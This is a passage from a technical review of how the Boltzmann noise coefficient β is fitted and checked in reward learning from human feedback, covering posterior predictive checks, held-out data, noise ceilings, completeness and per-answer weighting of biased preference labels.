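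These results show that the same noise setting can produce different patterns of error in different types of feedback. In the simulated comparisons, noise alters the rewards, so most errors occur on pairs with similar rewards, roughly as in the Boltzmann model. In the demonstrations, noise alters the recorded positions and actions by an amount that doesn't depend on the reward at stake. If people made errors like those in the demonstrations, their fitted β would be lower where mistakes lose more reward. No people took part, so the results can't show which types people find harder, and Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic noise levels for each type.

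Their treatment of demonstrations and corrections would also make β hard to measure. They train the reward function as if each demonstration were a choice between expert and random behaviour. That choice is so easy that it provides little information about β. They keep only the corrections that improve on the robot's path and compare each with the original, so the person always appears to choose the better path and the fitted β is infinite. If the engineers instead treat a correction as a choice among all the pushes a person could have made, a small improvement counts as a mistake when a larger one was possible, and β is finite.

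People praise or criticize a robot relative to what they expected, so a change in their expectations can shift the fitted β. Jeon and colleagues model praise as choosing the robot's path over the path the person expected. Suppose the robot earns 5 points and the teacher expected 3. With a β of 1, she praises it 88% of the time. Once she expects 5 points, she praises the same path only half the time. If the engineers still assume that she expects 3, her fitted β falls from 1 to 0. Changing expectations may also affect ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to paths with similar total rewards. Changing expectations could explain this, but so could noise or a preference for something the reward leaves out.

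If people can choose which type of feedback to give, the types will also cover different situations. A teacher might stop the robot only when it is heading for disaster and correct it when the problem is small. Her stops would involve much larger reward gaps than her corrections, so occasional lapses could produce a lower β for stops even if she lapsed equally often in both. Jeon and colleagues point out that the choice of type also gives information about the reward. But engineers who want to compare coefficients should decide in advance which type the teacher gives in each situation.

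## Checking the model's predictions on held-out choices

The engineers can also test their model without comparing coefficients. They fit β to some of the annotator's choices, then check whether the model correctly predicts the held-out choices, which are the ones they set aside.

Checking predictions on held-out choices helps when the coefficients multiply different quantities, as they can for demonstrations and emergency stops, because predictions about behaviour don't need a common scale. It can also show that a model is wrong when its coefficient stays the same. For example, the engineers fitted a β of 1.07 on both the cooking and travel forums, although the model was wrong about the annotator's accuracy at both gaps.

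### The procedure

A posterior predictive check compares real choices with choices simulated from the fitted model. With held-out data, it has five steps:

1. Set some choices aside and fit the model to the rest. This gives a posterior distribution, which says how plausible each value of β is given those answers.
2. Draw one value of β from the posterior.
3. Use that value to simulate an answer to every held-out question.
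4. Compute a test quantity from the simulated answers, such as the share of correct answers at a gap of 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, and compare the simulated values with the value from the annotator's real answers.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe the simulation for checks that reuse the fitting data. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, present the version with held-out data. In both, each simulation uses a new draw of β, so the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about β as well as the randomness of the choices.

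Take the annotator who answers 10% of the pairs at random and otherwise has a β of 2. The engineers fit the plain Boltzmann model to 400 pairs with a gap of 0.5 and 400 with a gap of 3, and hold out another 400 of each. The posterior is centred on about 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.08. On average, they would find:

| Reward gap Δ | Model predicts | She gets | Miss if β is exactly 1.07 | Miss allowing for uncertainty in β |
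|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 70.8% | 3.2 standard errors | 3.0 standard errors |
| 3 | 96.1% | 94.8% | 1.3 standard errors | 1.0 standard errors |

At the small gap, the model predicts about 252 correct answers out of 400, and she gives 283. The predictive p-value, which is the share of simulations in which the test quantity is at least as large as the real one, is about 0.002. A value near 1 would count equally against the model, since it would mean that her score was below almost all the simulated ones. Real samples vary around these averages, but a two-sided check at the 5% level would reject the model about 86% of the time.

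A likelihood-ratio test on all 1,600 answers would catch this error almost every time. But it needs an alternative model for comparison, in this case one with a separate β at each gap. A predictive check needs only a quantity the engineers can compute, so it can reveal a problem before anyone has a better model.

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the real value against the simulated ones instead of only reporting a p-value. One of their examples is a model of death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, in which the rate must rise with age at an increasing pace. An overall measure of misfit gave an unremarkable p-value of 6.3%, but a plot showed that the model fitted much worse at the oldest ages. A model of an annotator could likewise fail at one gap even if a single p-value for all of the annotator's choices is unremarkable.

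### Why the fitting data are too lenient

If the engineers run the check on the same answers they used to fit β, the model can pass even when it is wrong, because they have already adjusted β to match those answers. The problem is worst when the check uses the average reward of the options she chose. Maximum likelihood sets β so that the model's average reward equals hers, so the simulated values are centred on the real one and the p-value is about 0.5 whether the model is right or wrong.

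The annotator discussed earlier, with a fitted β of 1, got 93 of 100 pairs right at a gap of 1 but only 78 of 100 at a gap of 2. She passes the check on average reward perfectly, but her accuracy is 4.5 standard errors above the model's prediction at a gap of 1 and 3.1 below it at a gap of 2.

Moran and colleagues prove a similar result for a Gaussian model with an unknown mean. If the test quantity is the sample mean, the p-value on the fitting data tends to 0.5 even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean never converges. On new data, the probability that the same test rejects the Gaussian model tends to 1 as the sample grows, because the new mean can be far from the old one.

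Held-out data improve a check on average reward less, because a person choosing between two options can't produce such extreme averages. With the random answerer and the same mix of gaps in both halves of the data, the check would reject the model only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the model were true. The engineers need a better test quantity as well as new data.

For other quantities, the harm from checking on the fitting data depends on how strongly they influence the fitted β. In the example with 400 pairs at each gap, the pairs with a gap of 3 supply about 85% of the information about β, so the fitted model closely matches her accuracy there. If the Boltzmann model is true and the engineers run two-sided checks on the fitting data at the 5% level, the accuracy check at the small gap would give a false alarm about 2% of the time, and the one at the large gap practically never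 would. Checks that raise so few false alarms will also miss many real errors.

Flexible reward models make this worse because they can fit an annotator's mistakes as well as her preferences. Moran and colleagues tried a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations. When they let the coefficients vary too freely, the model overfitted. The held-out check rejected it, but the check on the fitting data did not. Rescaling the p-values from the fitting-data check to give the right number of false alarms didn't help, because the original values contained no information about the error.

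Holding data out leaves fewer answers for fitting and for checking, as Moran and colleagues acknowledge. If a test quantity barely depends on β, reusing all the data may be better. The result also depends on which answers go in which half, so the engineers should choose the split before they look at the answers.

### What to hold out

The simplest design holds out random choices, which tests whether the model describes the same annotators on the same mix of questions. If some pairs of options appear more than once, all the answers to a pair should go into either the fitting set or the held-out set. Otherwise a flexible model can memorize the answer to a pair and seem to predict it.

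Holding out whole people tests whether the model describes annotators whose choices weren't used to fit it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half the population has a β of 0.53 and half has a β of 1.59, and everyone judges 100 pairs with a gap of 1. A single β of about 1 correctly predicts that new annotators will average 73%, but it also predicts that their individual scores will have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, when the real figure is about 11. For a hierarchical model, the engineers should draw a new β for each simulated person from the fitted population. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, in the guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, mentions checks of this kind for hierarchical models.

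Holding out a whole context tests whether a β fitted in one context also works in another, as a constant β assumes. For example, the random answerer's β of 1.77 on close pairs predicts far too few mistakes at a gap of 3. If the engineers fit β to 400 close pairs and hold out 400 with the larger gap, she makes about 21 mistakes on the held-out pairs. Even allowing for the uncertainty in β, only about three simulations in 10,000 would contain that many. Conversely, fitting to the large-gap pairs gives a β of 0.97, which predicts 62% correct at the small gap instead of 71%.

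A random split can miss this error. If the engineers fit a separate β at each gap and hold out random choices, their model will predict her accuracy correctly at both gaps. But the model has no β for any other gap, so it can't make a prediction there until they add a rule for choosing one. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction for experiments on games. Splitting individual choices at random measures how well a model predicts play in familiar games, whereas holding out whole games measures how well it extrapolates to new ones. Bobu and colleagues used the second design in their path experiment, predicting choices among four paths from choices between two.

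A failed prediction in a new context doesn't show why the model failed, since a model with a constant β would also fail if the annotator were simply noisier there. To test whether a change in noise is enough to explain the failure, the engineers can refit β alone on some of the answers from the new context and predict the rest. For the annotator who reads only the opening of long summaries, the β fitted to long pairs with a gap of 1 is 0.47, which predicts 87% correct at a gap of 4. She gets 74%, because she still guesses whenever the difference comes after the opening. If length had only halved her β, the value fitted at one gap would have predicted her accuracy at the other.

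Holding out a block of consecutive answers can't replace holding out a whole context, because the block may contain only contexts the model was already fitted to. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, simulated decision-makers in surroundings that switched between volatile and stable every 40 trials, and held out blocks of 80. Each block included both conditions, so the models had already been fitted to data from both. A model with one fixed precision, the counterpart of β, still predicted the held-out trials much worse than one with different settings for each condition. But the main difference between conditions in these simulations was a stronger tendency to ask for hints in volatile surroundings, which someone who let only β vary would have missed.

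### Choosing test quantities

A model can score well on average at predicting individual choices but fail to produce the behaviour the engineers care about. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) demonstrate this in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* with simulated choices between two symbols. One symbol gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 15 trials. A model that tended to repeat the last choice predicted the next one better than a model that stayed after a reward and switched after a loss. But when the repetition model generated choices on its own, it couldn't follow the swap because it ignores rewards.

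The engineers should choose quantities that their model could get wrong. They can first compare accuracy across reward gaps, which tests the shape of the choice rule. Comparing accuracy between similar and dissimilar options, with the reward gap held fixed, tests whether β depends on what the options have in common. In the rectangle experiment described earlier, one β fitted to equal numbers of similar and dissimilar pairs would predict 76% correct for each, instead of 85% and 67%.

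Similarly, a β fitted to one type of feedback should predict behaviour in another. If the β fitted to the teacher's comparisons is 1, the model predicts that she will lose 6.7 points on average in the earlier 25-step demonstration. Suppose she loses 9 points on average in her held-out demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the prediction would be off by about 4.6 standard errors if β were known exactly. The engineers would still have to work out whether she finds demonstrations harder than comparisons or whether they have assumed the wrong options.

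It also helps to check how often she picks a dominated option, which is no better than the alternative in any respect and worse in at least one. The Boltzmann model can predict too many of these mistakes or too few. If the dominated option is only slightly worse, with a gap of 0.1, a β of 1 predicts that she will pick it almost 48% of the time. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan data, people made errors only about 6% of the time when there was no trade-off. At a gap of 6, the random answerer's pooled β of 1.07 predicts fewer than two mistakes in 1,000 pairs, but she makes about 50. A hundred such pairs would usually be enough to reveal her lapses.

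Some contexts suggest a particular test quantity. In one study that Palminteri and colleagues describe, people saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories they came from. A model with a fixed amount of noise at the moment of choice, much like a constant β, predicted that choices would be equally variable however many patterns people saw. But their choices became more variable as the sequences got longer. A model with noise in the processing of the patterns reproduced this increase. Palminteri and colleagues call only the rejection of the first model definitive, because later data may contradict the second.

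In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins simulate how often a person learning from feedback stays with an option after a reward and switches after a loss. They also separate performance in the first ten trials from that in the last ten. Engineers could use the same quantities when annotators learn a calibration reward as they go.

As with tests on many contexts, the engineers should choose a few test quantities before they look at the held-out answers. If they change the model because it failed, they need fresh answers to test the new model, because the old answers have influenced it.

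### Repeated questions and the noise ceiling

No model can predict choices perfectly if the person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Repeated questions measure this inconsistency and so set a noise ceiling, which is the best performance any model could achieve. They can also separate noise from an unmeasured preference, which a fitted β can't do.

Take the earlier annotator with a β of 1 and an unmeasured taste for tone. With an accuracy gap of 1 in every pair and a tone spread of 2, she picks the more accurate summary 64.8% of the time, and the engineers fit a β of 0.61. If that model were true, she would give the same answer to a repeated pair with probability

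0.648² + 0.352² = 54%.

The annotator repeats her answer 72% of the time, because each summary has the same tone both times and so influences her in the same way. With 100 repeated pairs, the model's prediction would be off by about 3.5 standard errors. An annotator with no preference about tone and a real β of 0.61 would be equally accurate but would repeat her answer only 54% of the time.

The engineers should leave enough time between repeats for her to forget her first answer. If she remembers it, she will seem more consistent than she is, and they may look for a missing feature that doesn't exist. They should also swap the positions of the two summaries. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the left-hand one would look perfectly consistent.

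The repeated pairs can be used to estimate how accurate any model's predictions could be. The error of a prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probability that she picks summary A and her actual answer, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. Always predicting 50% gives an average error of 0.25. If her answers to a pair are independent, the lowest average error that any predictor can achieve is half the rate at which she contradicts herself. She contradicts herself on 28% of repeated pairs, so the lowest achievable error is 0.14. The model with a β of 0.61 has an error of 0.228, so most of her predictable behaviour is still unexplained.

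### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues express this as a single number, called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

For the annotator who cares about tone, the model achieves (0.25 − 0.228) / (0.25 − 0.14), or about 20%, of the possible improvement over predicting 50% every time.

Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. They collect many answers to each question, predict the average answer, and test the predictions on answers they left out. In one application, 179 students each said what sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table reduced it to 65.58. Expected utility theory, in which people value money along a curve, reached 99.67, so its completeness,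 the share of the lookup table's improvement that it achieved, was only 11%. A version of prospect theory reached 67.38 and was 95% complete. No model that uses only the prizes and probabilities could do much better, even though an error of 67.38 looks large on its own.

The ceiling depends on what information the predictor is given. If the engineers' lookup table has one row for each accuracy gap, it can't predict the pairs above any better than the fitted β does, since they all have the same gap, so the model would be 100% complete. With one row for each pair, the model is 20% complete. A large difference between the two figures suggests that the engineers should look for a missing feature before they change the choice rule.

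The ceiling also depends on whose answers go into the table. The students differed in their attitudes to risk, and averaging their answers treats those differences as noise. If half the annotators always prefer a formal summary and half always prefer a casual one, a pooled table can correctly predict at most 50% of the answers on such pairs, even though each annotator is perfectly predictable. To measure one person's noise, the engineers need repeated answers from that person.

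A model can have high completeness and still be wrong. For the random answerer, with half the pairs at each gap, a β of 1.07 is 97% complete, even though the held-out check rejects it most of the time. At the small gap alone, it is 86% complete. Getting the easy pairs roughly right greatly reduces the squared error, and the model's error on the close pairs adds little to it. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that completeness varied with the questions. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another set, in which one move was clearly better against an opponent playing at random.

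A model can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can approximate synthetic data sets. A high score would be more impressive for a model with one β and a known reward, which can fit very few patterns, than for a model with a separate β for every question, which could fit most of them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that scores a theory's whole distribution of predictions, so a theory scores lower if many of its possible parameter values fit badly.

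### Using a flexible predictor as the benchmark

Most RLHF projects have only a few answers to each pair, too few for a lookup table, so the engineers can instead train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, and test it on the same held-out choices. If it predicts much better than the Boltzmann model, the Boltzmann model is missing a pattern in the choices. If it doesn't, the test is less conclusive, because the network may have missed a pattern too. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that such a benchmark gives only a lower bound on the best achievable performance.

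Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, compared models on 9,831 choices between gambles. They began with a Boltzmann model that had one coefficient for all problems, and used a neural network to learn how people value money. On problems not used for training, this model predicted which gamble most people preferred 81.4% of the time. Learning how people weigh probabilities as well raised this to 82.3%. An unconstrained network that took both gambles as input together reached 84.8%.

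In the first two models, the value of a gamble doesn't depend on the alternative. The unconstrained network's success is good evidence that something about the pair matters, but we can't tell from the figures alone whether it changes the values or the noise. Prospect theory fell furthest short of the unconstrained network on dominated gambles and on choices between a likely loss and high uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that switches between two value functions and two ways of weighing probabilities, and predicts a fixed rate of choosing dominated gambles. Its score of 84.2%, almost as good as the unconstrained network's, supports using dominated options as a test quantity.

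Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested more directly whether noise depends on the question. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two moves per player. A model with fixed noise, limited reasoning about the opponent and aversion to risk was 82% complete, measured against a neural network. They then let another network set both the player's own noise and how noisy the player expects the opponent to be for each game. With players who reason two steps ahead, this model was 96% complete. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised completeness only to 97%.

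This shows that constant noise predicts badly across games, but it is weaker evidence that the noise itself changes. If people usually pick the move that the model values more, a noise parameter that can differ in every game can match almost any choice rate, so it can also compensate for errors in the model's values. Zhu and colleagues looked for independent evidence by building an index of complexity from features of the games that predicted the fitted noise. In a second experiment with new games, people took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less certain of their answers. Both correlations were significant but weak, at 0.23 and 0.24, so difficulty probably explains some of the variation in fitted noise, but errors in the model could explain much of the rest.

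## How far the signal can be trusted and how to act on it

To measure how well a shifting β detects wrong models, researchers would need people whose rewards and choice processes they already knew. They could then count how often β moved when the model was wrong. Nobody knows a real person's choice process in that much detail, so the closest thing to a direct test is a set of simulations by Ghosal and colleagues.

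### Simulated people with known biases

The simulated people crossed the same grid of coloured tiles as in the calibration experiments. They followed the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1, but each had a bias that made them misjudge the value of moves. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. People with an "extremal" bias cared about the most intense moments of a path and neglected the rest. For each bias, Ghosal and colleagues computed the β that would best fit the person's demonstrations with unlimited data, repeated this for many reward functions, and took the variance of the fitted values.

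The fitted β varied little between reward functions for short-sighted people, however strong their bias, and varied more for optimists. A test for this drift might catch the optimists but would probably miss the short-sighted people. Missing them may matter less than it seems, because fitting β improved reward learning for short-sighted people and made no difference for optimists.

An important exception was a discount factor of 0.1, at which each further step into the future cuts the weight of a reward to a tenth. The variance of β was close to zero, and the Boltzmann model matched the person's behaviour almost perfectly. Yet a program that used the fitted β still learned the reward less well than one with the bias built in. Nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour equally well, so the choices couldn't identify the right one. This may be because such a short-sighted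 person sees hardly any difference between moves. If a difference of 1 feels like 0.1, she picks the better move only 52% of the time, and any reward function will predict that if β is near zero.

The extremal bias gave a low variance in the fitted β at every level. Where the variance was lowest, the fitted β again did worse than the true model of the bias. So a stable β doesn't show that the human model is right, even with unlimited data and hundreds of reward functions to compare.

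Variance is also a poor measure of drift when the coefficients are small. Values of 0.05 and 0.15 differ by a factor of three but have a variance of only 0.0025, whereas 1 and 1.5 have a variance of 0.0625. Comparing log β would avoid this.

The simulations varied only the reward function, not the difficulty of the task, the similarity of the options or the type of feedback. Short-sightedness can change β a great deal when the questions change, as it did for the shopper who considered only immediate rewards. Changing the colours' values on a grid may leave the balance between immediate and later rewards roughly the same, which would keep β stable. Engineers who suspect short-sightedness should vary that balance deliberately.

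### A low β under every candidate reward

In their work with the cup-carrying robot arm, Bobu and colleagues checked whether β was low under every reward the robot could represent, rather than comparing β across contexts. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. For each weighting, it calculated the probability of nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. If the most probable β falls below a chosen threshold under all 19 weightings, the robot raises a flag. The threshold has no natural value, so Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated demonstrations.

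The method was tested on demonstrations from 12 people. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weighting. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β to about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. When people had to keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for, β was low under every weighting.

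The method was less successful when people had the same instruction but started from another position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop as well, so the robot assigned a high β to the laptop-avoidance reward and those demonstrations would not have been flagged. But comparing the two starting positions would have given engineers a clue, since β under that reward was low from one position and high for some paths from the other. Bobu and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but the difference suggests that drift in β can sometimes reveal an error that its level doesn't.

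In another case, β was too low even though the robot had the right feature. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration often looked noisy, and only the pooled data clearly identified the reward.

One limit that Bobu and colleagues acknowledge applies equally to drift. A rich set of candidate rewards can explain almost anything, so the robot attributes a wrong set's errors to slight noise in the human's choices. Suppose the annotator cares about something the engineers don't measure, and the engineers include 100 irrelevant features, each as likely to favour one summary as the other. After five answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one feature agrees with all of them and so gets a very high β. After 20 answers,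 the chance is about 1 in 10,000. More answers help if the questions vary enough to separate the features.

Engineers also can't tell from a low β whether the rewards or the Boltzmann model is wrong. The people who lowered the cup gradually may have wanted a smooth movement, which would be a feature missing from the rewards, or they may have been unable to plan the path that the robot considered best. Someone who was simply careless would also have a low β.

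### Four combinations

The fitted β can be stable or can move, and the reward function and choice rule can be right or wrong. All four combinations occur:

| Fitted β | Reward and choice rule | One possible cause | β in two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Right | The annotator is equally reliable in both | 1 and 1 |
| Stable | Wrong | Tone always adds half as much reward as accuracy, and the engineers omit it | 1.5 and 1.5 |
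| Moves | Right | She is tired in one context | 1 and 0.5 |
| Moves | Wrong | She answers 10% of pairs at random, and the gaps differ | 1.77 and 0.97 |

How much a shift should worry the engineers depends on how often they expect a real change in noise, the cause in the third row. Suppose they think the model is as likely to be wrong as right, and that a wrong model would produce a significant shift 70% of the time. If the model is right, they expect a real change in noise 30% of the time, which their test would detect 70% of the time. When the noise hasn't changed, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A right model would therefore produce a significant shift 24.5% of the time, so seeing one raises the probability that the model is wrong from 50% to only 74%.

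If the engineers mix both kinds of question in one session and can rule out a change in noise, a significant shift raises the probability to 93%, and the absence of one lowers it to 24%. These inputs are invented, and a 70% detection rate is too high for errors that barely move β. But the calculation shows why controlling for noise can help more than collecting more answers in the original design.

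### Letting β vary by context

The simplest response to a shift is to keep the reward function and use a different β in each context. The case for this is strong if the Swait–Louviere procedure indicates that all the weights changed by the same factor, and there were enough data to detect a difference in scaling. It is stronger still if a β refitted at one gap predicts held-out choices at the others.

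Separate coefficients also help a program decide which type of feedback to ask for. In simulations where a person had the same β for every type, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, and less informative when it was high. They then simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. Using the right coefficients was particularly important here, because a program that assumed a β of 1 for every type underestimated how informative comparisons were.

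If the engineers can't estimate a context's β well, a low guess is usually safer. When Ghosal and colleagues applied an assumed β to demonstrations by short-sighted people, 0.5 worked better than 1, and 5 worked worse. Guessing low is a disadvantage if the engineers need the reward values themselves. For people who followed the Boltzmann rule, underestimating β made the inferred values less accurate, although the behaviour those values led to was about as good.

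A β that varies only by context can't correct a mistake that most people make. Suppose three out of four annotators pick the wrong answer to a question. The fitted log-odds of the right answer are then −1.1, so its fitted reward is 1.1/β lower than that of the wrong answer. Lowering β widens this gap, and no positive β reverses it.

### Assigning β to each answer

Horter and colleagues avoid this problem by letting β depend on the answer as well as the question. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The program then sets

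β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. (This θ has nothing to do with the reward weights.) On the larger of their two data sets, they used a k of 30 and a θ of 0.4, so an answer with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05.

They used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The other, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. They generated the preference labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a typical biased one and, by default, marked the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune a language model, which then answered new questions.

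Before tuning, the language model chose the correct answer to 42.4% of the CogBias questions. After tuning, the results depended on β and on the mix of labels:

| Correct to biased labels | β = 1 for every answer | β assigned by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

If the reward model can fit each question separately, it gives the correct answer the higher reward exactly when the β values of the correct labels add up to more than those of the biased labels. With three biased labels to one correct one, the correct label's β has to be more than three times that of the biased labels. A fixed β can't meet this condition, and neither can one that depends only on the question. On the smaller data set, Horter and colleagues got 9.4% correct when they set β from the question alone, about the same as the 9.9% with a β of 1. When β depended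 only on the chosen answer, the model got 54.6% correct.

The program assigns this β rather than fitting it to anyone's choices, so a low value is not evidence that people were noisy. It also doesn't define a model of choice. Suppose the correct answer is worth 1 more than the biased one, and the judge would assign a β of 0.95 to anyone who picked the correct answer and 0.05 to anyone who picked the biased one. The formula then gives the correct answer a probability of 72% and the biased one 49%, which add up to 121%. Engineers can use these values as weights, but they can't simulate choices from them for a predictive check.

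The results are good evidence that the weighting works when the judge can recognize the mistakes. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four with accuracy below 55%, it was at most 1 point higher. Horter and colleagues also corrected the CogBias judge's scores using 20 labelled examples per bias, which they used to find the types on which the scores pointed the wrong way and reverse them.

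Textbook biases are probably an easy case because the correct answer is known. An annotator's preference for a confident summary might be a bias or what she actually wants, and a judge that lowers β for it treats it as a bias without her input. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret answers only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally.

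### Changing the choice rule or adding features

If the annotator's log-odds aren't proportional to the gap within a single session, the engineers need to change the choice rule. Adding a rate of random answers will account for a ceiling on accuracy, and the similarity-weighted model may help if near-copies are the problem. The engineers should first fit the new rule with one β for all contexts. If β stops moving and the rule predicts fresh answers, they have a reason to prefer the new rule to separate coefficients.

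Sometimes no choice of coefficients can make a Boltzmann model fit people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can produce them, even with a different positive β for every pair. Averaged in log-odds, the comparisons between {a, b} and {c, d} favour a and b, but the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives a and b the lower average reward because it assumes the wrong choice rule.

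Adding a feature to the reward function makes more sense when repeated questions show that the annotator is too consistent for her fitted β. In the confident-tone example, the engineers fitted coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. If they add tone to the reward function with a weight of 1, both become 1. This agreement doesn't confirm the new model, because they could always have found one weight that made the two coefficients agree. They should test the model by using it to predict something else. For a pair with the same tone and an accuracy gap of 2, it predicts that she picks the more accurate summary 88% of the time. If she does so only 73% of the time, tone alone doesn't explain the shift.

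Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer set of rewards whenever β is low under every reward in its current set. The new set would need more data, and their warning about rich sets would apply to it. Engineers who respond to each shift by adding features may get a stable β only because their reward function can fit any behavior.

### Modelling the bias itself

If engineers know what the bias is, modelling it directly should work better than fitting β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were both short-sighted and prone to the extremal bias, and measured the reward lost by acting on what the program had learned. On their scale, 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. The loss was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures may not differ.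 Fitting β gave most of the benefit of using the true model for these simulated people, but none of it for optimists.

Some people estimate rewards more accurately as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models a person who applies the Boltzmann rule to her current reward estimates, whose average error falls towards zero over time. Suppose an annotator with a β of 1 at first perceives a reward gap of 2 as 1. Engineers who assume that she knows the true rewards would fit a β of 0.5, which would rise to 1 as she learned. If she initially underestimates every gap by the same proportion, her choices are indistinguishable from those of someone who becomes less noisy. If she has to learn about only one feature, the fitted weight on that feature will rise relative to the others, and the Swait–Louviere procedure can detect this change.

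The Boltzmann model is unsuited to habits because, when the reward is known, a person's earlier choices don't help to predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that people choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward) multiplied by a starting weight, which can favour policies with little randomness. Someone who follows a slightly inferior policy will keep making the same mistakes, so each choice helps to predict later ones.

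In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, worth 4, 5 and 1, and takes the route worth 4 four days in a row. With a β of 1, the Boltzmann model still gives the route worth 5 a 72% chance on the fifth day, while the policy model gives her usual route a 73% chance. Refitting β barely helps the Boltzmann model. The best fit to the four days is a β of 0.27, which still gives the route worth 5 the highest chance, 48%, and her usual route 36%.

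Habits can therefore make the fitted β drift. If the same commuter always takes the best route home, her fitted β is infinite for that trip and 0.27 for the trip to work, although she is perfectly consistent on both. Engineers should also learn less from repetition than the Boltzmann model implies, because once they know that she has a habit, a fifth trip by the same route is little further evidence of what she values.

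Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game where two players prepare and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the next action no better than random guessing, on a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player within one episode, which lasted under three minutes. A simulated robot partner trained with the policy model also scored better than one trained with the Boltzmann model.

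Horter and colleagues give a consistent mistake less weight so that it doesn't influence the reward, while Laidlaw and Dragan use it to predict the next mistake. Both approaches rely on outside information. The language-model judge has to detect the bias, and the policy model requires a known reward, which was clear in Overcooked. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better reward learning, but leave that for future work.

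Engineers with several candidate models of bias might pick the one that best predicts held-out choices. This is sensible, but it can select the wrong model when samples are small. In a pilot for *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), researchers fitted three models to each participant's first six maps in a search task and tested them on the last two. The model that had generated the choices did not always predict best on those last two maps.

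### Ignoring the input

When the engineers can't explain an answer, they can stop learning from it. In a Bayesian model, this is the same as setting β to 0 for that answer.

Bobu and colleagues built a gradual version for people who push a robot arm to correct it. Recalculating the full grid after each push would take too long, so they estimate β from the effort of the push:

β = k / (2λ(effort − least effort)).

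Effort here is the squared size of the push, and least effort is the smallest value that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight given to effort. If k/(2λ) is 1 and the least effort is 4, a push with an effort of 4.5 gives a β of 2, and one of 14 gives a β of 0.1. A large sideways push that barely moves the cup towards the table probably wasn't about the table.

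The robot converts β into a probability that its features can explain the push, and learns less when this probability is low. To make the conversion, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their corrections. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

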